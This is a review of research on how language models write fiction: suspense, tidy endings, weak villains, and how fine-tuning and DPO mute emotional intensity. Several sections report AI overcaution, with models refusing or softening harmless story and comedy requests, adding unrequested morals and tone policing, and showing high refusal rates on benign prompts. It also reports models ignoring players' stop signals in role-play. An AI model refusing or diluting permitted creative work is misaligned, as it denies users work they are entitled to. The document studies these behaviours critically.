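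Both versions are gentle, and neither ends in disaster. The pipeline made the second harder to predict without making it much darker, which suggests that a model's stories can gain tension while their valence stays roughly the same. Sui and colleagues did not measure valence across the 32 pairs, so it is unclear how often this happens.

The human check is also a reason for caution here. Based on the judge's answers, the three pipeline stories in the check had a slightly higher no-rate (0.69) than the three written without the pipeline (0.67). When the team estimated the rates using the scholars' answers instead, the pipeline stories fell to 0.58 and the others stayed at 0.67. The researchers treat this as a warning rather than a result because it depends on a few positions in six stories.

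Other experiments support the idea that planning can create suspense. In *Creating Suspenseful Stories*, Xie and Riedl (2024) generated pairs of stories in which only one version had clues that prepare the reader for a character's plan to fail. Readers found the version with clues more suspenseful in 58% of comparisons and the version without them more suspenseful in 11%, with the rest tied. These clues make a bad outcome seem possible before it happens, so the reader has something to worry about.

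In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini read human stories piece by piece and rate the suspense of each piece from 0 to 100. They then trained a second model on these ratings to predict how suspenseful the next part of a story should be. The writing model, either GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-27B, wrote six versions of the next part, and the system kept the one whose suspense was closest to the prediction.

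Across suspense stories and stand-up comedy, this brought the ups and downs 12% to 35% closer to those in human work. Putting a human example in the prompt helped by less than 5% or not at all. In comedy, Qwen without guidance tended to put a punchline in nearly every segment, whereas the comedians alternated between setting up a joke and delivering it. Constant punchlines leave the audience with little to wait for, as does resolving every problem immediately.

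The pipeline results suggest that models can write tense stories, because the same model wrote both versions. But they do not show that training taught the models to avoid tension. Sui and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning in the pipeline experiments, so some of the low tension may come from writing without a plan. A writer who has not decided on the ending cannot easily hide it from the reader. Letting the models think for longer may not be enough to fix this, since Li and colleagues tried it and found no consistent improvement.

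### How model stories resolve

A tidy resolution settles every conflict and often states the lesson, but it need not be happy. A story about a dying mother can end with her death and still be tidy if her daughter makes peace with it and explains what she has learned.

*StoryScope* provides the largest comparison of such endings. Its researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to create a writing prompt from each of 10,272 short stories in published anthologies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then each wrote a story from every prompt. The human and model stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, several times the length of the models' stories on EQ-Bench.

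To decide what to measure, the researchers had GPT-5.1 convert 600 of the stories into structured outlines, compare the versions from each prompt and propose questions that would distinguish the writers. After merging duplicates, they had 304 narrative features, each a question with a fixed set of answers. One is whether the protagonist's choices or outside events bring about the resolution. Gemini 3 Flash then answered every question for every story.

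| Narrative feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The protagonist's choices drive the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| The conflict ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally ambiguous | 59% | 38% |

These differences are large, but many human stories have the same traits. About half of the human narrators comment on the theme, and more than half of the human stories have no subplots. As with Man in a Hole plots, the models exaggerate patterns already found in human stories.

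The features also affect tension to different degrees. Having the plot depend on the protagonist's choices does not make a story dull, since heists usually work that way. Inner acceptance is more likely to lower the tension, because it can end a conflict without anyone winning or losing. If the magician decides outside the museum that she no longer needs the painting, the guard is no longer an obstacle. Moral ambiguity can keep a story open, since a reader may know what the heroine did but not whether she was right.

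Model stories were also more linear. On a scale from 1 to 5, human stories scored 1.96 for using jumps in time to delay a revelation, and model stories scored 1.68. Surprises in human stories led to more rethinking of earlier scenes (3.28 compared with 2.95). These gaps are modest, but like the 100-Endings results, they suggest that models hold back less information. Model stories did slightly more than human stories to make readers care about the characters before danger arrived (2.99 compared with 2.76), so the models' weakness may lie more in keeping the outcome uncertain than in giving readers someone to worry about.

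Claude had the most distinctive profile of the five models. Its events escalated less than those of any other model or the human authors, and it favoured epilogues and quiet endings. The same version of Claude had the lowest late no-rate of the three models that Sui and colleagues tested with their pipeline. GPT-5.4 went against readers' expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27% to 36% for the other models, and it tended to leave reconciliations partial or ambiguous. GPT-5.2 likewise kept its endings open for longer in the 100-Endings tests. Claude's stories were therefore calmer than GPT's by two quite different methods, although the two studies tested different versions of GPT.

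Gemini's stories are the best evidence that tidiness and positivity can occur separately. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings of the five models but also the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories in places that the scoring model labelled bleak and oppressive. A story with a bleak setting can still end happily, but a general preference for positive content would probably produce fewer such settings, so it is unlikely to explain Gemini's tidy endings by itself.

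Refusals cannot explain these traits either. The models refused only 24 of about 51,360 requests; Claude refused 13 and Gemini 11. Even if all 24 missing stories had been tense and unresolved, the percentages would barely have changed. But the models may still have softened stories without refusing to write them, for example by turning a murder into a misunderstanding.

### Language-model scoring and published authors

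Language models both proposed the features in *StoryScope* and scored them, so the differences might partly reflect how those models read. Gemini 3 Flash scored its own stories, though the researchers removed the writers' names. Its answers were highly consistent when it repeated the task. Two people answered 240 of the questions, covering 12 stories. Gemini's agreement scores with them were 0.91 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the two people's score with each other was 0.74.

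This suggests that Gemini usually applied the questions as a person would. Twelve stories are too few to rule out a bias that affects human and machine prose differently, but such a bias would have to be large to produce a gap of 25 percentage points in thematic comments. GPT-5.1 looked for questions that separate the sources, and the features in the table are among those the researchers picked out for their large gaps. The differences are real, since the researchers measured them on stories that GPT-5.1 had not used to propose the questions, but human and model stories may not differ this much in most respects.

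Some of the gap may also be the usual difference between a published story and a first draft. Editors had selected the human stories for anthologies, and their authors could revise them, whereas the models wrote each story once. The amateur stories in the 100-Endings study partly test this explanation. They held tension less well than *The New Yorker*'s, so skill and selection matter. They held it better than the models' stories overall, but not consistently among stories of similar length.

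The prompts may be a bigger problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them from the finished human stories, with instructions to convey the theme in no more than 120 words. The human authors never saw these prompts. One prompt calls for a story about a scientist whose work examining burned human remains ends up "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that follows this prompt will probably write about inner change and may well state the theme. A short prompt also has little room for subplots, so a model may leave them out because the prompt doesn't mention them.

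The prompts could therefore have inflated the figures for stated themes, inner acceptance and missing subplots. Prompts are a weaker explanation for the low tension in the 100-Endings study, which did not derive its prompts from finished stories. The bookshop prompt asked for "a quiet, ambiguous moment" at the end, but Claude still settled the question of attraction with a third of the story left.

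## Villains, violence and other dark material

Suppose a user asks a chat model for a monologue by a woman who is slowly poisoning her husband and enjoying it. The model may refuse and offer to write something else. It may soften the material, so that she weeps and pours the poisoned tea away. It may write the cruel monologue but add a moral, such as a last line about hatred harming the person who feels it. Or it may write what the user wanted, but a content filter may then remove the text.

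The model itself does the refusing, softening and moralising, while a filter is a separate program that blocks stories. Users tend to call all of this censorship. Switching off the filter would bring back the blocked stories, but it would not make the villains in other stories crueller. Softening is the hardest of these behaviours to count, because the user gets a complete story and may never learn what the model left out.

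### ChatGPT and Bard in 2023

In late 2023, ChatGPT showed users its whole answer before OpenAI's moderation system checked it. If the system found a clear violation, a red notice replaced the text. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes a prompt based on an episode of *Game of Thrones* that led to a red warning and no script.

In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024), Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues tested the filter on a large scale. They collected synopses of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular television shows, replaced most of the characters' names, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from the synopses. They ran these scripts through the filter, along with 81 real scripts from the same shows.

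OpenAI's filter flagged 69.1% of the real scripts, 18.6% of GPT-3.5's and 17.2% of GPT-4's, mostly for violence. It was much stricter than American television, flagging half of the real scripts from shows rated TV-PG, which warns only that a show may be unsuitable for younger children.

Length could explain much of the gap between real and generated scripts, though the gap might also suggest that the models toned down the violence. A longer script has more chances to include a fight, and real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about twenty times the 576-word average that the researchers' prompt had produced in a pilot test.

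The longest synopses, which described episodes scene by scene, offer better evidence of softening. The filter flagged these prompts more often than it flagged the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, so some of the objectionable content seems not to have reached the scripts. GPT-4 may have toned it down, or it may have skipped scenes to fit an episode into a few hundred words. Some of the "scripts" were refusals with nothing to flag, including one that began "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill this request".

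Mahomed and colleagues conclude that OpenAI was building moderation into the models. They may be right, but they acknowledge that the small difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be because GPT-4 wrote milder versions of the same stories or because it wrote different ones.

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson et al., 2024) reports on workshops in which 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then discussed the results. Their complaints included refusals and softening. One comedian, whose material has dark moments, said the model stopped writing anything because it seemed to classify the jokes as signs of suicidal intent. Another had asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion, although the model wrote a monologue from the perspective of a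 white man when someone else asked for one. A third said the model was softening a show by removing its gay language.

The comedians also found the jokes bland, like "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Most of them thought a different approach to moderation could reduce the refusals. But they also saw deeper limits, since the models have no life experience to draw on and no information about the audience in the room. The workshops did not include a less restricted model, so they cannot show how much funnier one would have been.

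### Refusals in newer models

The models in these two studies are now several generations old, and outright refusals of ordinary story requests have become rare. *StoryScope* reports a refusal rate of under 0.1%, which appears to be the closest thing to a current figure for fiction. But its prompts came from anthology stories, so the rate is a poor guide to how models respond when a user asks for a torture scene.

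In general tests, refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to be harder, the rates ranged from 15.2% to 45.2%. The poisoner's monologue also sounds dangerous but is harmless, and models might refuse a set of similar requests much more often than they refused *StoryScope*'s anthology premises. This is only a guess, because neither XSTest nor FalseReject focuses on fiction.

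The same paper separates the model's refusals from blocks by a filter. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, a filter blocked 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Filters caused almost three quarters of the failures, but someone who saw only the combined rate of 23.6% could easily blame the model's training for all of them.

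A filter can also block a story for reasons unrelated to how dark it is. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026) tests models on designing interactive stories. When its researchers tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the system rejected four harmless prompts as "violative cyber content", and trying again did not help. That category is about hacking, so such a block doesn't show whether the model is willing to write a bleaker story.

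Refusals are difficult to count automatically. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, found that older models relied on fixed phrases. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, declined to write explicit content but said it was "happy to help with other creative story ideas". Newer models give more varied explanations, and some change their approach partway through an answer. According to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. A program that looked for such phrases counted refusals to 32.8% of all prompts, while judges who considered the whole answer counted 20.9%. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses in a more conversational way, the program counted too few refusals, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

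### How well models play villains

A model that agrees to write a villain may still write a weak one. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. It uses 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. The model receives a character's profile, a scene and an instruction to play the part as an expert actor.

A language model then compares the performance with the profile. It lists each inconsistency and rates it from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The character's score is

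S = 5 − 0.5·D − 0.1·M + 0.15·T

where D is the sum of these ratings, M is the highest single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. Suppose a cunning queen speaks six times, and the rater finds one lapse of severity 3 and another of severity 1. Her score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.6. The last term compensates characters with more lines, who have more chances to slip.

| Moral level | Description | Mean score |
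|---|---|---|
| Paragon | Virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Means well but has faults or uses questionable methods | 3.14 |
| Egoist | Puts their own interests first, without necessarily being malicious | 2.71 |
| Villain | Sets out to harm others, like Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Scores fell at every step, but by far the largest drop, 0.43, came between flawed but good characters and egoists. Scores fell only another 0.09 from egoists to villains. The result was much the same whether the prompt said "you are" the character or "you are playing" the character.

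Yi and colleagues blame safety alignment, their term for training that makes models safe and well behaved. The benchmark cannot test this explanation directly because it included only finished chat models. Without a base model or a helpful-only model for comparison, it cannot show whether a model without harmlessness training would have played the villains better. The paper also cites differences between models and between character traits as evidence, but these support the explanation less strongly than Yi and colleagues claim.

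### Doubts about the safety explanation

The paper says that highly aligned models' performance drops most when they play villains, and names the Claude family as its main example. But it relies on the models' reputations and doesn't measure how much safety training each one received. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came tenth of 18 entries on the villain ranking with a score of 2.56, slightly ahead of xAI's Grok 4, at 2.54. The Chinese model Qwen3-Max came last.

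Claude's scores did not fall unusually far either. With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 lower on villains than on paragons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.64 lower. The drop was 0.72 for Grok 4 Fast and 0.61 for DeepSeek V3.1.

The largest drop is also hard to explain by harmlessness training. A model trained to avoid harm should struggle most when a character starts hurting people on purpose, but scores had already fallen by then. A lack of examples is unlikely to explain the drop either, because egoists are not rare in fiction. They made up 27.5% of the characters in the full dataset from which the researchers drew their test, more than the paragons did.

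The penalties for individual traits are similarly mixed. Negative traits had a higher average penalty (3.41) than positive ones (3.16), as the paper's explanation predicts. Among villains, however, the penalty was 3.33 for "Cruel" and 3.74 for "Loyal". Only 23 of the villains were loyal, so their average is less certain, but loyalty had a penalty of at least 3.42 at every moral level. There is no obvious reason why harmlessness training would make a model worse at portraying loyalty. Loyal villains may be difficult to portray because they have to be both devoted and dangerous.

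Villains' penalties were also higher for "Deceitful" (3.54) and "Selfish" (3.52) than for "Cruel". Training could still be responsible, since developers train chat models to be honest and to put the user's needs first. But the problem would then come at least partly from that training, rather than from teaching the model to avoid harm.

The models did not typically fail by making villains too nice. In the paper's main example, Maeve, a manipulative fairy queen, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the original novel, she changes shape to seduce him, and he turns her down. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he shoves her and threatens to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, which topped the villain ranking, wrote a tense exchange of calculated smiles and subtle provocations. The rater deducted 16 points from Claude's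 scene and 8 from GLM's.

Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deception more than aggression, but they offer no evidence for this beyond the pattern itself. Two of the rater's four complaints about Claude's scene suggest another explanation. Maeve and Erawan both say too much too soon, when she gives away the location of an important object and Erawan reveals a family secret. This resembles the weakness in the 100-Endings tests, where models settled a story's main question long before the end. Schemers depend on hidden information, so a model that cannot hold information back will write them poorly even if safety training has not discouraged deception.

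This would be a problem of craft, but extra reasoning does not seem to solve it. The seven models tested both ways had an average villain score of 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

The scoring has weaknesses too. The rater is a language model, and its own training may lead it to misjudge what makes a good portrayal of a villain. The score also includes a bonus for speaking, and four extra turns earn a character about as much as the 0.59 gap between paragons and villains. If villains tended to have fewer lines than heroes, the bonus could explain part of the gap.

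Given these objections, the evidence still shows that most models played characters less faithfully as the characters became less moral, but it doesn't show that harmlessness training was the cause.

### Villains before and after preference optimization

*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap with different characters and made one of the comparisons missing from Moral RolePlay. It tested five open models with 211 characters, about half of them immoral. In multi-character scenes, all five scored 17% to 24% lower when most of the cast was immoral. Whether the characters were famous or newly invented made little difference.

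They also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morals while keeping personal details such as name and background. Making moral characters immoral lowered the largest Qwen model's score by about 22 points, and making immoral characters moral raised it by 3.5. The change in morals clearly mattered, since the score moved in opposite directions. But the fall was much larger than the rise, so rewriting a profile may itself lower the score, perhaps by making the character less coherent.

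Jun and colleagues tested the effect of training by comparing OLMo 3.1 32B after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after DPO, a form of preference optimization. GPT-4o judged how closely the characters followed their profiles, how human they seemed and how good the story was.

| Score | Mostly moral cast | Mostly immoral cast |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the profile, after SFT | 15.88 | 13.44 |
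| Faithfulness to the profile, after DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Average of all three scores, after SFT | 19.70 | 15.37 |
| Average of all three scores, after DPO | 25.42 | 17.79 |

After direct preference optimization (DPO), the model told better stories about immoral characters, but those characters were only about half as faithful to their profiles as before. Moral characters became slightly more faithful. A general loss of acting ability would have affected both groups, so DPO seems to have weakened its portrayal of villains in particular. A later round of RLVR, in which programs check the answers, did not close the gap.

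This is better evidence than the villain ranking because it follows a single model through training. But the comparison shows only the combined effect of DPO. Preference data can reward a helpful tone, clear prose and safe content together, and the researchers did not remove the safety examples to see whether the villain portrayals improved. There was also a gap in the average scores before DPO. Part of that gap may come from the earlier fine-tuning, and part may have nothing to do with training. As the researchers acknowledge, immoral profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to act out.

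The models could play villains better than they did by default. Jun and colleagues ran a model on two versions of a character's profile, one complete and one without the immoral entries, and doubled the difference between the scores it gave each possible next word. For example, if "obey" scored 1 without the immoral entries and 2 with them, the method raised its score to 3. Without further training, faithfulness in mostly immoral casts rose from 6.39 to 14.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 for Mistral Small. A separate safety classifier still flagged fewer than 0.7% of the characters' lines.

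Telling Qwen to stay in character helped much less. It raised the overall score for immoral casts from 18.88 to 19.70 and lowered the score for moral ones. The model could therefore portray these villains, but an ordinary instruction did not bring that ability out. The method's success doesn't explain why, because the method strengthens whatever the model had taken from the immoral parts of the profile. That could help whether training had suppressed the villainy or the model was just giving the profile too little weight.

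### Dropping the role

In an interactive game, a model can start out as a convincing villain and then abandon the role. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a hostile game character who was supposed to stay menacing but respect any signal from the player that the scene had gone too far. Another language model acted as the player in 240 eight-turn conversations with each of three models.

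Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of its conversations, while Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B continued the role-play despite the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of theirs. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary play, because the researchers designed the conversations to put pressure on the rules. Claude's failures were concentrated in conversations where the player tried to use controls outside the story or step out of the role-play, which makes dropping the role easier to understand.

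Ghate and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training made it less willing to play the villain, but they did not test a version of Claude without that training. Their comparison does show that chat models can fail in different ways. A developer who measured only how often a model broke character would rate Qwen and Gemma as the better villains, even if they stayed in character after a player asked them to stop.

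### Changing the tone and adding a moral

Researchers have studied villains much more than unwanted morals and changes of tone. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (Li, Qu and Chang, 2026) looked for both in 24 writing sessions with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, covering four forms (folktale, poem, children's book and novel) and six topics. Three topics were dark or sensitive (a serial killer, a narcissist and a virus). The others were people ageing backward, a book that rewrites itself and making breakfast.

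In each session, the researchers sent messages designed to bring out particular behaviours, then voted on whether each one had appeared. They found tone policing, which includes softening intense language and discouraging negative emotion, in five sessions (20.8%). They tested for it by asking for a character's dialogue in slang or internet language, so the figure is weak evidence of how Gemini handles cruelty. Three of the five cases were folktales, and the researchers suggest that Gemini may have been trying to preserve a traditional style.

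The test for moralising was a request for a hero who realises that lying was the only way to save the day. The model added an unwanted lesson or ethical comment in six of the 24 sessions (25%). Only one of the six was among the 12 sessions on dark topics, and the other five were among the 12 on harmless topics.

The paper describes such behaviours as frequent by-products of safety alignment, but it tested no model without that training. A model that added morals to guard against harm would probably add more of them to stories about serial killers than to stories about breakfast. The researchers suggest that Gemini wrote more cautiously and briefly about dark topics, which left less room for commentary. Counting morals would not detect that kind of caution. The difference may also be due to chance, because a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time with 12 sessions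 in each group.

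## At which training stage fiction loses its intensity

Most research on model fiction tests finished chat models, so a weak villain or an upbeat plot could have come from any stage of training. Researchers can narrow down the stage when a developer releases checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints for its OLMo models, and Jun and colleagues used two of them to show that OLMo played villains less faithfully after DPO.

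*Narrative Flattening*, a paper from the University of Chicago, measures the emotional intensity of OLMo's fiction at four checkpoints. In the paper's largest set of stories, hostile emotions fell mostly during SFT, and surprise and curiosity fell mostly during DPO. The last stage, reinforcement learning, changed little. The finished model's prose expressed slightly more sadness than the human originals, so it was not especially cheerful.

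### Four versions of one model

The researchers took 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from the workshop collection Tell Me a Story and 100 from the public website StoryStar. They cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. The base version of OLMo's 32-billion-parameter model and its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR each wrote five continuations from every cut. The researchers compared each continuation with the rest of the original story.

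The emotion measurements come from a small language model that gives each sentence one of 28 labels. The model had learned the labels from Reddit comments, so it was trained further on literary prose labelled by GPT-5.5. The labels were then grouped into families, including "conflict" (anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust) and "surprise–curiosity" (surprise, curiosity, confusion and realization).

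Suppose a story is about two brothers dividing their father's farm. Of its last ten sentences, two express anger, one describes a brother realising that the deed is missing, one expresses grief, and six describe the kitchen. The ending would score 20% conflict, 10% surprise–curiosity, 10% sadness and 60% neutral. The labels record only expressed emotion, so a poisoning described calmly would probably count as neutral.

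### Which emotions fell at each stage

The table shows the percentage of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories. It leaves out a small remainder, including amusement and relief.

| Emotion family | People | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise–curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
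| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Fear and nervousness | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

After SFT, conflict was already about half the human level, and the two later stages lowered it by only another 2.9 points. Surprise–curiosity was still above the human level after SFT, and DPO then cut it almost in half.

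The paper adds these two families together and calls the sum affective charge. People's stories had a charge of 41.0%, and the model's had 36.6% after SFT, 22.0% after DPO and 20.7% at the end. Most of the shortfall in affective charge therefore appears at DPO, even though conflict falls mainly at SFT. The charge stays close to the human level after SFT because extra surprise and curiosity make up for much of the missing anger.

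The stage at which intensity drops also depends on how much of the story remains. When the models continued from the 40% mark, the SFT version's text had about the same charge as human writing (42.5% and 42.0%). When only the last tenth remained, its charge was 29.2%, compared with 39.5% for human writing. The SFT version's shortfall is therefore concentrated near the ends of stories. After DPO, the charge was between 20% and 23% at every starting point tested.

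### Muted rather than cheerful

The finished model wrote slightly more sad and fearful sentences than people did, and slightly fewer warm ones. A general push towards positive emotion should have reduced sadness and increased warmth, but both changed little after SFT. In the story about the farm, the brothers would still mourn their father but shout at each other less.

This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's plots were unusually upbeat. One reason may be that OLMo had to continue stories by other writers, and a melancholy *New Yorker* opening encourages a melancholy continuation. GPT-4 received only the first few sentences of a plot. The Chicago researchers expect larger effects when a model writes a whole story by itself.

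Another reason may be that sentence labels, like average valence, can miss how a story ends. OLMo's stories could have had upbeat endings that the labels did not capture.

### How far the base model can be trusted

The base model expressed hostile emotion in nearly half of its sentences, more than twice the human share. Post-training reduced that share to below the human level.

The paper overstates this overshoot when it says that the finished model was further from the human level than the base model on all three main measures. In percentage points, this is true only of neutral sentences, and the difference there is small. On conflict, the finished model was closer to the human level, at 12.3 points below it, than the base model, at 26.7 points above it.

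The base model also may not have been writing normal fiction. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence (498 words in 12 sentences), while people and the DPO checkpoint both averaged about 16. A long sentence has more room for an emotional phrase, so it is probably less likely to be labeled neutral. The researchers also generated all the text at a temperature of 1.2, a fairly high setting that makes unlikely words more common and can make a base model's text less coherent.

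The base model behaved much more like people on the other two collections. The table gives the percentage of conflict sentences in each.

| Collection | People | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Tell Me a Story | 11.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| StoryStar | 9.9 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

On StoryStar, DPO reduced conflict by 2.6 points and SFT by 1.3. SFT caused most of the drop in the other two collections, but the drop it caused on *The New Yorker* was much larger than its usual effect. In all three collections, the finished model wrote at most a little over half as much conflict as people did.

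The finished model also adapted less to its source. The emotional charge of human writing ranged from 23.2% on StoryStar to 41.0% in *The New Yorker*, a difference of almost 18 points, while the finished model's varied by only 3.3 points. The *New Yorker* stories were the most heavily edited as well as the most charged, and OLMo's continuations fell furthest short of them. This weakens the argument that post-training made the prose more professional by cutting excess emotion, as editors sometimes do.

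### The change of prompt and the emotion labels

The base model received only the opening of each story. The other three versions also received an instruction to finish the story at about its original length, in the same tone and voice. Some of the change between the base model and SFT could therefore come from the added instruction.

To check this, the researchers gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. Its charge on *The New Yorker* fell from 79.0% to 68.9%. The SFT version's charge on the same stories was 36.5%, so the instruction alone can explain about a quarter of the drop from base to SFT. It made almost no difference on the other two collections. The SFT, DPO and RLVR versions all received the same prompt, so this problem does not affect comparisons between them.

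The emotion labels are another source of uncertainty. On test sentences, the classifier's emotion family matched GPT-5.5's about 66% of the time, and the classifier found only about half of the conflict sentences. The researchers argue that such errors make people and models look more alike, so the true difference is probably larger than the measured one. That holds if the classifier makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. But its training and test sentences came from published literary prose, and it may misread a model's prose in other ways. For instance, if OLMo tends to express anger through gestures that the classifier misses, some of the conflict that seems to be missing is still in the stories.

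No readers took part in the study. The researchers say they cannot tell whether people would find the later versions less compelling, and they make no claim about the quality of the stories.

### More even pacing

*Narrative Flattening* also measures how evenly a story moves from one subject to the next. An OpenAI embedding model turns each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers calculate the distance between each sentence and the next, then divide the standard deviation of those distances by their average:

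unevenness = standard deviation of the steps / average step

A story with four steps of 1.1 has an unevenness of zero. A story with steps of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.4 has the same average step, but its unevenness is about 0.16 because it stays near one subject and then jumps.

On *The New Yorker*, people's continuations scored 0.104, the base model's 0.096, the SFT version's 0.089, and the DPO and RLVR versions' 0.081. More than a third of the gap between people and the last two versions therefore existed before post-training. On the other two collections, the base model's continuations were at least as uneven as people's, and the gap appeared only during post-training. On Tell Me a Story, all of the gap appeared at the SFT stage.

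The finished model's average step was slightly longer than people's, so the difference between them was not simply that the model took smaller steps. When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the human score fell by 0.023 and the finished model's by only 0.005. Much of the unevenness in the human writing therefore came from the order of the sentences.

A story can be evenly paced and still tense, as one of the paper's examples suggests. In a human story, a snorkeller floats contentedly until a bell clangs and everyone is called back to the boat for lunch. In OLMo's version, a shadow moves along the seabed while the snorkeller holds still and waits. The human version is much more uneven (0.42 compared with 0.11), but OLMo's is arguably more suspenseful.

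### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The researchers repeated the test with three other model families. They had only a base model and a finished chat model for each, so the results show the overall effect of post-training but not which stage caused it. The table gives the charge on *The New Yorker*. The human figures differ because each comparison used a different set of matching stories.

| Model | People | Base model | Finished chat model |
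|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 32B | 41.0% | 79.2% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% |

Post-training lowered the charge of the other three models' fiction on all three collections, although Llama's fell by less than three points on the two amateur ones, Tell Me a Story and StoryStar. Only OLMo ended up far below the human level. After post-training, the other three were within about two points of that level on *The New Yorker* and stayed above it on the amateur collections.

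There is fairly broad evidence that post-training makes a model's fiction calmer, but the overshoot may be specific to OLMo. The paper does not give separate conflict figures for the other model families. Those models may still write too little anger, with extra curiosity hiding the shortage in the combined score, as it did for OLMo after SFT.

### How much of OLMo's data was about safety

OLMo's developers publish their training data, so researchers can count the examples meant to make the model safe. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on these models, lists the data for each stage. The chat model's SFT started from a model already fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning, so the SFT checkpoint reflects both rounds of fine-tuning.

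| Stage | Total prompts | Safety prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT round, for reasoning | 2,253,916 | 86,224 | 3.8% |
| Second SFT round, for chat | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5.1% |
| DPO | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10.3% |

The report describes the data for the final reinforcement learning stage as general chat, maths and code, and names no safety category.

*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which describes the same DPO data, reports almost the same number of safety pairs. According to the paper, the pairs train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with cyberattacks, and to answer harmless questions that happen to contain sensitive words. Some of the safety data therefore discourages excessive caution. A model that learned to answer those harmless questions well should have less trouble writing a murder in a detective story.

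Safety data was a small minority at every stage, but it may still have had a substantial effect. Kutasov and colleagues found that a small set of conversations changed Claude's behaviour as much as a set 28 times larger. The shares also don't reliably show which stage had the strongest safety training. Safety prompts made up twice as large a share of the data in DPO as in the second SFT round, but DPO had only about a quarter as many of them.

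On the developers' safety tests, OLMo's 32B model scored 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 at the end of training. DPO halved surprise and curiosity without making the model safer by this measure. Growing caution is therefore a less likely explanation for the change, although a test of safe answers may not detect caution in fiction.

The remaining 90% or more of the data could also have made the stories less intense. For the SFT stage, the developers replaced answers from older OpenAI models with new ones from GPT-4.1, and they used DeepSeek R1 to write the chat and safety answers in the reasoning round. If those models write calm fiction, OLMo could have learned to write calmly by copying them. The calmness would then originally come from how OpenAI or DeepSeek trained their models.

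DPO could have had a similar effect. In many of the preference pairs, one answer came from a large Qwen model and the other from a very small one, and the developers always treated the large model's answer as better. For other pairs, an OpenAI model judged the answers. If the large Qwen model wrote calmer stories than the small one, DPO would have favoured calm stories even though no rater had expressed a preference for them.

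A better test would train two otherwise identical models, one with safety data and one without, and have both continue the same stories. OLMo's developers trained a similar pair while choosing their data. They fine-tuned one copy of an earlier model on 100,000 reasoning examples and another on the same examples plus up to 100,000 safety examples. They compared the two on tests such as general knowledge, maths and coding, but not on fiction.

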